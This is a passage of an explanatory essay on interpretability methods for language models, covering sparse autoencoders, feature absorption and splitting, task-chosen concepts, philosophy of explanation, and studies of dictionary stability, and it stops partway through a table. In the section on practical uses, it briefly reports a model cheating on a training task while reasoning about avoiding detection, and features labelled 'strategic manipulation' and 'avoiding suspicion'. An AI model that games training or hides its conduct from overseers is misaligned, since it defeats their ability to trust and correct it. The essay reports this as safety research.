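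*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) supports part of this argument without assuming anything about how the activations arose. Dorrell derives conditions that the features must meet for no small change to the dictionary to lower the loss. Features with any directions meet the main condition if, whenever one of them is off, the others still vary over their full range. Sparse features that turn on and off independently behave this way. For example, whether a passage contains a citation has little to do with whether it mentions a dog.

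The other main advantage of sparse dictionaries is that researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. To train a probe for deception, a researcher needs examples of deception, and the probe will detect only deception. A dictionary might contain a feature for a habit that nobody suspected the model of having. A probe is the more direct tool for a concept researchers already have in mind, but safety researchers also need to know about concepts they haven't thought of.

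### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In the 1990s, neuroscientists trained sparse dictionaries on photographs of natural scenes and found that the entries resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to a one-layer model with 512 neurons in its MLP block, which they called the simplest language model that nobody understood. They trained autoencoders on eight billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, and studied one with 4,096 entries in detail.

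They argued that a typical feature was interpretable, and that several of its features had specific causal effects and matched no single neuron. Similar features also appeared in other models, which suggested to them that features are not just an accident of one network. But they took no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Cunningham and colleagues developed the approach independently at about the same time.

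Researchers then trained sparse dictionaries on models that people use. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million entries on Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of them remained active, and showed that strengthening a feature could change what the model wrote. In June of that year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4.

Gao and colleagues tested how much of GPT-4 their dictionary had captured by replacing the activations at one layer with the rebuilt versions and letting the model continue. On the usual scale, where 0% is the damage from setting the activations to zero and 100% is no damage, the dictionary scored 98.2%. But setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. They preferred to measure the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as the patched GPT-4.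 This was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4, a figure that gives a better idea of how much is missing.

The reconstruction error fell predictably as the dictionaries grew, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other structure, or noise, that a sparse dictionary can't capture at any size.

Researchers have since put dictionary features to practical use. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists them among its practical methods for investigating the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a sparse autoencoder trained about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers estimate which of its features most affected a given output, and have found features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".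 Google has published dictionaries for its Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, so researchers elsewhere can study features without training their own autoencoders.

Anthropic has also begun to use a method without a fixed dictionary, in which it trains Claude to explain its own activations in words (*Natural Language Autoencoders*). When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, these explanations indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. A sentence can express a combination of ideas that no dictionary has an entry for, but researchers then have to check whether the sentence accurately describes the activation.

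### What the sparsity penalty rewards

A dictionary can go wrong even when it reconstructs everything, as the example of the eggs and cubes shows. The layer's activation was (c, s), with colour c and shape s each +1 or −1. An entry's activity can't be negative, so a dictionary of properties needs four entries, one each for red, blue, cube and egg. A dictionary of objects also needs four, which point along the diagonals.

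| Dictionary | Active entries for a red cube | Total activity | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | "red" at 1, "cube" at 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Objects | "red cube" at √2 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for properties and 1.41λ for objects, so training favours objects. If the experimenter keeps only the k largest activities instead of applying a penalty, then with k = 1 only the object dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly, and with k = 2 the loss is the same for both.

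The reason for the difference is geometric. When a reconstruction is perfect, the total activity is the length of a path along the arrows to the activation. The property features follow two sides of a square, and the object feature follows the diagonal. Since a straight line is the shortest path, the dictionary with the least total activity would have a separate arrow for every direction in which an activation points. The limited number of entries prevents this. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary of 50 entries has room for the 20 properties but not for the 100 objects. A dictionary of 100 has room for either set, and the object features need less activity. Dorrell shows that very wide dictionaries assign entries to individual rays of data, and Gao and colleagues call the unlimited case "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

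In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) ran almost exactly this experiment. Every input combined one of two x-features with one of two y-features. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, placing the x-features at opposite ends of one axis and the y-features at opposite ends of another. Autoencoders trained on the compressed inputs mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations of an x-feature and a y-feature. Changing the learning rate or the strength of the penalty didn't reliably help.

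The experimenters were surprised that the dictionaries learned the diagonals even more cleanly when the strengths of the two features varied independently between 0 and 1. The sparsity penalty explains this too, because the diagonal features have a lower total activity on average. For strengths a and b, the property features have a total activity of a + b, which averages 1, while the diagonal features have a total of √2 times the larger strength, which averages 0.94.

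Anders and colleagues then made three quarters of the inputs contain only one feature. If the network keeps the same arrangement, the averages become about 0.63 for the properties and 0.77 for the diagonals, so the penalty should favour the properties. The autoencoders found the properties more often, but still not reliably. These failures seem to come from training getting stuck, since the loss now favours the properties.

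One reader of the experiment objected that learning the diagonals was a success, because the activations contained no trace of which features the experimenters had started from. This is correct about the activations, but activations at one layer don't show how the rest of the network uses them. Suppose that a later part of the eggs-and-cubes network names the object's colour, using c and ignoring s. The network then uses colour as a separate variable, but the autoencoder receives the same four points as before, so it will still learn the four objects.

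### Names except Lily

The same reduction in total activity distorts general concepts. Suppose a model represents an ordinary female name with an arrow p and "Lily" with p + q, where p and q are perpendicular and each has length 1. A dictionary with one entry for female names and another for what is specific to Lily has a total activity of 2 on "Lily". If it instead gives "Lily" its own diagonal entry and leaves the general entry inactive, the total is 1.41. The general feature then responds to female names except Lily, an example from *Tree SAE* (2026). Researchers call this *absorption*. Someone who used the feature to detect female names would miss some of them, and the feature's label would not indicate the exceptions.

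In *feature splitting*, the general feature disappears altogether. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In larger dictionaries it split into separate features for digits in base64, letters in base64, and base64 that encodes ordinary characters. Dorrell shows that in an optimal dictionary no feature is active only when another one is. "Base64" and "digits in base64" therefore can't both be in it, whatever the model represents, so the split doesn't show that the model lacks a general concept of base64.

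Dorrell's more favourable result is about features that occur independently, so it doesn't cover these cases. A digit in base64 never appears without base64, and in the eggs-and-cubes network an object that isn't red is always blue. How far to trust a dictionary therefore depends on how much of a model's knowledge consists of independent facts and how much is organised into categories and alternatives, and language has plenty of both.

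### The weak claim and the strong claim

Lewis Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind at the time, distinguished two claims that people often conflate when arguing for dictionaries. The weak claim is that many of a model's features are linear directions. Smith considers this well supported, and the success of probes, steering and dictionaries is evidence for it. The strong claim, which Smith thinks is probably false, is that the whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning that people can understand in isolation, so that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the entire model.

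The main counterexample is a loop counter, the variable a program uses to keep count when it repeats a step a set number of times. If a language model contained something similar, the counter might be a linear direction with a simple job, but it would not stand for anything in the text. A researcher who tried to label it from the passages that activate it most would find no pattern or a misleading one, because its meaning comes from how the rest of the program uses it. Smith doesn't claim to have found such a variable in a language model, only that the usual way of labelling features would miss it.

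Ordinary features can have a milder form of the problem. Finding an "Arabic" feature shows that the model represents whether a text is in Arabic, but not how it recognises Arabic. The feature might respond to the alphabet alone or also to grammar, and it would get the same label either way. Smith also doubts that concepts come in natural sizes. It isn't obvious whether a complete catalogue should contain "dog", "greyhound" or both, and with a sparse autoencoder the answer depends partly on how many entries the experimenter allows.

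Some features need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find several features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that can't be split into separate one-dimensional parts, including circles that represent the days of the week. A dictionary can approximate a circle with several directions, but a list of those directions doesn't show that the days form a cycle. Sparse autoencoders can still help researchers discover such structure.

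The choice between the two claims matters most for safety. Some researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous, which requires the strong claim. Finding one feature that represents manipulation and showing that it affects the model's behaviour requires only the weak claim.

### Replies and newer designs

Many defenders of dictionaries are content with the weak claim. Chan used to share the worry that dictionaries find cases instead of variables, but came to think that cases are useful too, as they are to a software tester. Cases help with the kinds of object already in the dictionary, but not with a new kind, such as the first green cube, which requires knowing that the model treats colour separately.

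The best answer to the problem of the loop counter is to study how features affect each other. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers linked features into circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, which read the residual stream at one layer and imitate the contributions of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then trace a feature's influence on later features, and they might recognise a counter by its connections even if the passages that activate it look random.

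These circuits are incomplete. Barez and colleagues explain that the imitation matches the original model on a given prompt only after researchers copy over the original's attention patterns and add a correction for the remaining error at each layer. When a test on an 18-layer model relied fully on the transcoders' reconstructions, the imitation's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

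Other researchers have changed the autoencoder to deal with splitting and absorption. *Tree SAE* builds a hierarchy into the dictionary so that a general feature and its special cases can coexist. *C²R* (2026) attributes both problems to choosing the sparsest description of each activation separately, which lets the dictionary describe the same concept differently on different tokens. It adds a loss term that rewards consistent choices across a batch, and reports much less splitting and absorption without reducing reconstruction quality.

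Such changes replace one assumption about how concepts are organised with a probably more realistic one. The autoencoder still learns from activations alone, so they don't settle whether the network uses colours or coloured objects. Transcoders do better in this respect because they have to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, but the sparsity penalty applies to them as well.

A more radical proposal is to change the model to suit the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe work by Miller and colleagues (2026), who train a language model further together with its autoencoder while forcing the dictionary's directions to be perpendicular. Each activation then has only one description in terms of the dictionary, and the model keeps most of its abilities. The features explain the new model better than ordinary dictionary features explain an ordinary model, but using them to explain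 the original model still requires showing that it works the same way.

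## The case for concepts chosen by the task

A third approach starts with a question about the model's behaviour and chooses the concepts that best answer it, whereas those who favour neurons or dictionary features choose the units first and then ask what those units can explain. An explanation of why a model called an object red should refer to colour, however many neurons or directions carry that information. A different question about the same picture may need a different concept.

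### Salience and versatility

A concept's *salience* is how much of a model's behaviour on a given task it accounts for. Its *versatility* is how many tasks and questions it helps to explain, alone or as part of a small set of concepts. Both are measurable. The names are working labels, not established terms.

Take the model that recognises red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. Suppose that the four kinds are equally common and that the model always answers correctly. A simple measure of a concept's salience is how often we could predict the model's answer from that concept alone. If the question is "is it red or blue?", colour lets us predict 100% of the answers. If we know only whether each object is a blue egg, we are right about the blue eggs, which are a quarter of the objects. Two of the other three kinds are red, so for those objects we guess "red" and are right two thirds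 of the time. The total is

¼ + ¾ × ⅔ = 75%.

If the question is "is it a blue egg?", the figures reverse. The concept "blue egg" gives 100% and colour gives 75%, because no red object is a blue egg and only half of the blue objects are eggs. Neither concept is therefore more salient in general.

This measure can understate a concept's importance. Only a quarter of the objects are blue eggs, so always guessing "no" also gives 75%, and colour seems to add nothing. An intervention can show that colour matters. Suppose the model works out colour and shape separately, and an experimenter reverses its internal value for colour. The answer to "is it a blue egg?" then changes for every egg and no cube, so it changes for half the objects. Mueller and colleagues describe a standard procedure of this kind, in which researchers change each part of a model in turn and rank the parts by their indirect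 effect on the output. To apply it to a concept, researchers first have to find the part of the network that represents it.

Versatility requires more than one question. There are seven ways to divide the four kinds into two groups, and each corresponds to a yes-or-no question. Four of the questions each pick out a single kind, one is about colour, and one is about shape. The last separates red cubes and blue eggs from the other two kinds.

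| Concepts we know | Questions we can always answer | Average accuracy over all seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64% |
| Colour | 1 | 71% |
| "Blue egg" | 1 | 79% |
| "Blue egg" and "red cube" | 3 | 86% |
| Colour and shape | 7 | 100% |

Taken alone, "blue egg" is a more versatile concept than colour, but colour and shape together are more versatile than any two object concepts. Colour and shape identify the object, so they answer every question about colour, shape or kind, while any two object concepts leave two kinds that we can't tell apart. We therefore need to score whole sets of concepts for versatility, because we can't find the most versatile set by scoring concepts one at a time and keeping the best.

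Even then, more than one set of concepts can tie for most versatile. An object is "matched" if it is a red cube or a blue egg. Knowing an object's colour and whether it is matched also identifies it, so these two concepts answer all seven questions too. We prefer colour and shape because people often ask about shape and almost never ask whether an object is matched. A measure of versatility therefore needs a list of questions, weighted by importance, and the list depends on what people want to know.

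### Explanations as answers to questions

Philosophers of science debated the role of such interests long before anyone tried to explain a language model. *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express several questions. Which question is being asked depends on the *topic* (the fact to explain), the *contrast class* (the set of alternatives to that fact), and the *relevance relation* (what kind of reason would count as an answer). For example, someone who asks why the blood circulates may want a cause, which is that the heart pumps it, or a function, which is to bring oxygen to the tissues.

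The contrast class can change the answer to a question. If we ask why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If we ask why he ate it rather than refusing, the answer has to mention his motives.

When a model answers "red cube", its internal value for colour explains why it didn't answer "blue cube", and its value for shape explains why it didn't answer "red egg". Neither explains why it answered in English rather than French. Activation patching always involves a contrast, because the experimenter has to choose a second prompt. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda expect that using a sentence about the Louvre as the second prompt would identify different parts of the same model than using an Italian translation of the first prompt.

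Van Fraassen also compares answers by whether they are likely to be true, whether they favour the topic over its alternatives, and whether another answer makes them irrelevant. In one example, a university rejects an applicant called Janet. It admits a lower proportion of women than of men because women tend to apply to departments with lower admission rates, though each department admits men and women at about the same rate. Once we know that Janet applied to history, learning that she is a woman doesn't change the probability of rejection, so her choice of department explains the rejection better than her being a woman. A concept that predicts a model's output can likewise be a poor explanation if it merely tends to occur together with the concept that determines the output.

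### The problem of variable choice

After settling on a question, a researcher still has to choose the variables for the answer. The philosopher James Woodward defends an interventionist account of causation, on which a cause is something one could change to change something else. He points out that researchers who describe the same system with different variables can reach different conclusions about what causes what.

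*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of several kinds. In the usual version of the example, one kind raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it, so a change in diet that raises total cholesterol could do harm or good, depending on which kind it raises. Total cholesterol is a poor choice of cause, even though doctors can measure it, because its effect has no definite value.

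"Blue egg" has the same problem when the question is about colour. If an experimenter changes the concept from "yes" to "no", the object could become a blue cube, which leaves the answer as "blue", or a red egg, which changes it to "red". *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* proposes a test that excludes such cases. A high-level variable is a good choice if it has the same effect however it is implemented at the lower level. Colour passes for the question "is it red or blue?", since the model gives the same answer for a red cube and a red egg. For "is it a blue egg?", "blue egg" passes but colour fails, because a blue egg and a blue cube get different answers.

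Woodward also suggests preferring variables that can each be changed without changing the others, and for which the relation between cause and effect stays the same when the surroundings change. Colour and shape meet the first criterion, but the four object concepts don't, because an object that stops being a red cube has to become one of the other three kinds.

There is some evidence that people choose variables in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* cites an experiment by Lien and Cheng, in which people preferred the level of description that maximised

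Δp = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause).

If the effect is the answer "blue", then the cause "it is blue" gives Δp = 1 − 0 = 1. The cause "it is a blue egg" gives only 1 − ⅓ = ⅔, because a third of the other objects are also blue.

### The intentional stance

A purpose can also justify ignoring most of what happens inside a system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three "stances" for predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance relies on what each part is for. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One could predict a chess computer's next move by calculating the flow of electrons through its circuits or by following millions of lines of code. It is much easier to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and to expect one of the best few legal moves.

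In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli applies this idea to systems that make decisions about people. Zerilli argues that an explanation is often good enough for judging such a decision if it gives beliefs and goals as reasons and reliably tracks what the system does. Courts and councils already explain their decisions this way, and nobody expects them to describe what happened in their members' brains.

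One of Zerilli's examples is a network that takes in 80 facts about a prisoner and predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend. Suppose it has learned to assign a high risk if the offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the prisoner is older than 21, and that it also counts earlier offences and bad behaviour against the prisoner. We could then predict a low risk score for a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence has a seriousness of 7. If we found instead that the network treats Hispanic heritage as a sign of risk, we would have grounds for a legal challenge. We could draw either conclusion without following the 80 inputs through the network's three hidden layers.

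Zerilli doesn't require anything inside the network to correspond to these "beliefs", and allows an explanation to be highly idealised if it predicts the network's behaviour. The explanation also has to be brief enough for a person to grasp, because a perfect simulation of the network would predict every decision without helping anyone understand why the network made it.

This argument is about judging decisions, and other purposes need other units. An engineer who wanted to stop the network from using a prisoner's heritage would need to know which weights to change, and a list of the network's "beliefs" doesn't include that.

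### Meaning as use, and holism

Smith's doubts about labelling dictionary features one by one lead to a related view, adapted from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, which can vary with the context. When Smith studied how small language models handle relative clauses, several dictionary features seemed to carry information about whether a noun was singular or plural, but the passages that most activated them suggested narrower meanings. Smith argues that a feature can have a narrow meaning in those passages and still simply mark number in the circuit for relative clauses. The neuron that Arora and colleagues found marking plural subjects, despite its label about a Portuguese word, may be similar.

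Smith also takes from Dennett the idea that a system can follow a rule without containing a part that represents the rule. A chess program might move its knights correctly because many of its parts together produce legal moves, even though no single feature represents how knights move. The rule still helps to explain the program's behaviour, but it would not appear in a list of the program's features.

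These arguments support choosing units by the role they play in a task. How a network uses a feature is a fact about the network, so a unit's role doesn't depend on what a researcher wants to know.

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) questions the idea that dictionary features are the basic parts from which a model builds word meanings. On that idea, the meaning of "king" might combine features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod instead defends a form of *holism*, on which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Language models represent these relations by placing words with similar meanings close together.

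Grindrod argues that features need not be parts of meaning just because adding them together reproduces the model's activations. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and the same column could be used to rebuild several different words. But what those words shared would come from ink and fonts, not from their meaning. Unlike the columns, dictionary features are often interpretable, and Grindrod accepts that this counts in favour of the view that they are parts of meaning.

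Grindrod then looks at which features are active on a particular word. In the phrase "growing grim" from *Moby-Dick*, four features from the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained are noticeably active on "growing". They respond to forms of the word "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. The feature for "grow" contains most of the word's meaning, which leaves little for the others to add. A random sample of features from one of Google's Gemma models includes features for air conditioning systems and video compression standards, which are unlikely to be components of other words' meanings.

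Grindrod concludes that features and words are equally basic units of meaning. If so, being in a feature dictionary doesn't by itself make a feature the right concept for an explanation. But this conclusion is about meaning, and a feature that isn't a basic part of any word's meaning could still be an important cause of what a model does.

### Choosing by purpose within interpretability

Several people in or close to interpretability research have reached similar conclusions. When a discussion about features becomes confused, Chan recommends asking what the network computes and which components would appear in a short description that suits the purpose at hand. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different goals can favour different divisions. In *Explaining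 AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook call a system opaque to someone who doesn't know the elements that matter for their goals, so the same system can be opaque to a regulator and clear enough to a user.

Mueller and colleagues surveyed the units that researchers use and concluded that the best choice depends on the goal.

| Goal | Suggested units | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
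| Explain a behaviour without a prior hypothesis | Fine-grained directions, such as dictionary features | They may not match what the network computes, and labelling them takes a lot of work |
| Test a hypothesis about how the model does a task | Directions or larger subspaces that fit the hypothesis | Researchers have to anticipate the mechanism |
| Find where in the model something happens | Neurons, attention heads or whole layers | Knowing the location doesn't explain how the model does it |

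A model has few layers, so researchers can test every one even with a slow method, but each layer does so many things that the result explains little.

Mueller and colleagues also list five criteria for judging a circuit. Two are faithfulness and completeness, which Arora and colleagues measured for their neuron circuits. The other three are that a circuit should generalise beyond the data researchers used to find it, be minimal, with no superfluous parts, and be something people can interpret. Researchers disagree on how to measure these criteria. For example, some count a circuit as faithful only if it reproduces the model's mistakes, while others require only that it perform the task well.

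Salience is closely related to faithfulness, but none of the five criteria is the same as versatility. A circuit for subject–verb agreement generalises if it works on new sentences, even if its parts explain nothing else. Someone who explains one behaviour at a time could meet all five criteria each time and still end up with an unrelated list of parts for each behaviour.

### Does the choice become arbitrary?

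One objection to letting the purpose determine the units is that a convenient purpose could make anything count as an explanation. Kitcher and Wesley Salmon made this objection to van Fraassen, whose theory places almost no limits on the relevance relation. Under his theory, someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. One reply is that current science doesn't accept astral influence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply relies mostly on what scientists already accept. The reply gives no guidance when scientists disagree about whether a model explains something, as interpretability researchers often do.

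A better reply is that our interests can determine the question without determining the answer. The encyclopedia treats this kind of dependence as harmless, since nobody thinks physics is arbitrary just because some people ask about starlight and others about electricity. The dependence would be a problem only if the answer still varied with our interests after we had fully specified the question. In the example of the eggs and cubes, we can ask about colour or about blue eggs, but once we ask about colour, the figures 100% and 75% are the same for everyone. Woodward likewise argues that when the goal is definite, the nature of the system determines which variables serve it.

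Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the interventionist account doesn't limit the choice of variables enough to show why high-level explanations are sometimes the best ones. For example, a pigeon might peck when it sees something red, when someone tickles it, or when someone offers it food. Saying that it pecked because one of these three things happened is true and covers more cases than "it saw something red", but it is a worse explanation. Some defenders of the account reply that context determines which alternatives a variable should cover.

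*Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) accepts that causal claims are relative to a chosen set of variables and argues that this relativity is useful. Someone who explains a neural network using chosen variables should state the question, the contrast and the variables along with the result, so that others can check whether a different choice would have changed it.

### Concepts that fit the outputs but not the computation

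A familiar concept can account for everything a model does without being the one the model uses. Mueller and colleagues describe a model trained on the moves of Othello, a board game in which one player has black pieces and the other white. Li and colleagues assumed that the model would track which squares were black and which were white. Nanda and colleagues later found that it tracks "my pieces" and "my opponent's pieces", and swaps these labels every turn. Describing the board by colour or by owner gives the same legal moves, so the model's outputs can't show which description it uses.

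For a given piece, let b be +1 if it is black and −1 if it is white, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The value "mine or my opponent's" is the product bt. This equals b on black's turns and −b on white's turns, so over many turns it is roughly uncorrelated with b. A researcher who looked for one direction that always stands for "black" could therefore easily conclude that the model has no representation of the board.

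Researchers can avoid this kind of mistake by treating a chosen concept as a hypothesis and testing it by intervention. One method, alignment search, runs the model on two inputs and looks for a direction in its activations that matches the concept. If a direction matches, copying only the component along it from one run to the other changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

For example, suppose we think the eggs-and-cubes model has a variable for colour. If we copy only a blue egg's colour into the run on a red cube, the model should answer "blue cube". Copying the coordinate c produces this answer. Copying the diagonal coordinate u also changes the shape, so the model answers "blue egg". The search would therefore choose c over u.

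Concepts chosen for a task can thus be faithful to the computation, provided researchers run such tests. But the tests evaluate a hypothesis and don't suggest a better one. They also have to restrict how a concept may correspond to activations, since a flexible enough mapping can make almost any hypothesis fit.

For some purposes, an explanation may only need to predict the outputs. According to Zerilli, one American tool for assessing the risk of reoffending uses 137 variables, yet its scores can be predicted from just the offender's age and number of earlier convictions. This is useful to a lawyer who wants to know what score to expect. But it doesn't show that the tool relies on those two variables, because other variables may be correlated with them. The prediction could also fail for an offender with an unusual history.

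### Concepts nobody thought to test

Choosing concepts by the task is riskiest when the task is to find out whether a model is dangerous, because researchers can't test a concept that hasn't occurred to them. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers could explain it only after they studied the model systematically and found neurons that respond to both images and text.

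Measuring salience on photographs without any writing would not have revealed the problem, because the concept "there is a written word in the picture" never varies in them and so appears to have no effect on the model's answers. A completeness test on the same photographs would also miss the problem, because the appearance of the objects would account for everything the model did.

Looking for versatile concepts offers some protection, because researchers have to try many kinds of input to find concepts that explain many tasks. If these inputs included street signs or book covers, the appearance of objects would no longer account for all of CLIP's answers, and researchers would have to look for what was missing. This works only if the inputs include a case that triggers the unknown behaviour, so researchers could still miss bad behaviour that occurs only in rare circumstances.

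A stronger reply is to let other methods propose the concepts. Mueller and colleagues recommend searching without a hypothesis, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then using interventions to find which results matter for the task. They also suggest having language models generate many hypotheses, which researchers could then test automatically. The task would still determine which concepts appear in the explanation, but the search would cover much more than the task. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that such broad investigations can take far more time and labour than developing a method for one specific purpose.

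## Whether a network has one correct set of units

Chemists use the same list of elements to describe rust and table salt. The elements they mention depend on the question they are asking, but the list stays the same. If a neural network had a list of units like this, researchers would have no reason to use different units for different tasks.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique and complete, and if its units are atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller ones. Some researchers had hoped that a sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary would find these units. Leask and colleagues tested this by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

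### Is a dictionary complete?

Suppose two autoencoders learn from the same activations, and one has a larger dictionary. If the smaller dictionary is complete, the larger one can only describe the same things in more detail. To check this, Leask and colleagues copied entries from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error, a method they call *SAE stitching*. If the error falls, the new entry adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, whereas if it rises, that information was already there and is now counted twice.

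They used eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B. They could not try every combination of entries, so they sorted entries by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. GPT-2 entries with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error, so they counted these as new.

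Of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, which has 768 entries. One of these 657 responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts have a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error was higher than the larger one's by 0.48 on text where this entry is inactive and by 0.77 where it is active, so the smaller dictionary seems to lack something specific to this phrase.

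Leask and colleagues found new entries at every doubling up to 12,288, and the error kept falling up to the largest dictionary, which had 98,304 entries. On this evidence alone, a defender of dictionaries could reply that even the largest was too small.

### Is "Einstein" one unit?

Simply training larger dictionaries is a problem because some of their entries closely resembled several entries of a smaller one, as if they were combinations of them. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the first one's direction vectors instead of on activations. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries of its own.

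A meta-SAE with 2,304 entries split each arrow in a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 into about four parts on average. The parts of the arrow for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The arrow for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

In a test of whether such parts make sense, a language model read the descriptions of an entry's parts and picked the correct entry from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. Larger dictionaries therefore add missing information, but they also combine concepts that smaller ones keep separate. The preference that the sparsity penalty creates for a "red cube" entry over separate "red" and "cube" entries thus also occurs in a language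 model.

The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the arrows. The rest may be noise, or it may include something about Einstein beyond his being a famous German scientist. Even a perfect decomposition of an arrow wouldn't show that later layers use the parts separately. Still, the experiment undermines the expectation that larger dictionaries will converge on atomic units.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and keep the one that works best for the task, though they can't predict which size that will be. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries. If their advice is right, dictionaries differ less from task-chosen concepts, because the units still come from the autoencoder but researchers choose how fine they should be based on the task.

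### Training the same dictionary twice

Uniqueness is easier to test, because researchers can train the same autoencoder again from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for one block of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features appeared in both dictionaries. They found similar instability in three language models, though autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty were more stable than those that keep only the k largest feature activations. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

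In the best reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

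Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can come from a stable structure. Suppose that part of an activation can point in any direction within a plane. One run might cover the plane with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300. The runs share no features, but both have found the same plane. This supports the idea that training finds something real, but it also means that individual features are not always the right units.

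A stable feature can still be incorrect. Both runs minimise the same loss, so they can make the same mistake. For example, both might learn one feature for red cubes and another for blue eggs when the network uses colour on its own.

### What random networks and random dictionaries can score

Many researchers take people's ability to label dictionary entries as a sign that the entries are the model's own concepts. If that is right, entries from an untrained network should be much harder to label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each entry, then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the entry was active.

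For the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. This can happen because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a dictionary can have an easily labelled entry for that word. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random input each time it appeared, scores fell to about chance.

They could tell the trained networks from the random ones by counting how many different tokens activated each entry. In the trained models, but not the random ones, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Labelling scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model. So a good labelling score doesn't show that a dictionary has found anything the model learned,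 but other measurements can.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known features stored in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, the design that keeps the k largest activities recovered 99.9% of them, and three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the first design recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Yet all four designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

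They then trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding part of each dictionary at or near random values. In the "frozen" versions, either the arrows or the encoder's weights stayed at their random starting values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each arrow could move but its cosine similarity with its starting direction had to stay at least 0.8. The figures below are for Gemma, and the last row measures how cleanly one can edit a single fact, such as the country a city is in.

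| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen arrows | Frozen arrows | Frozen encoder |
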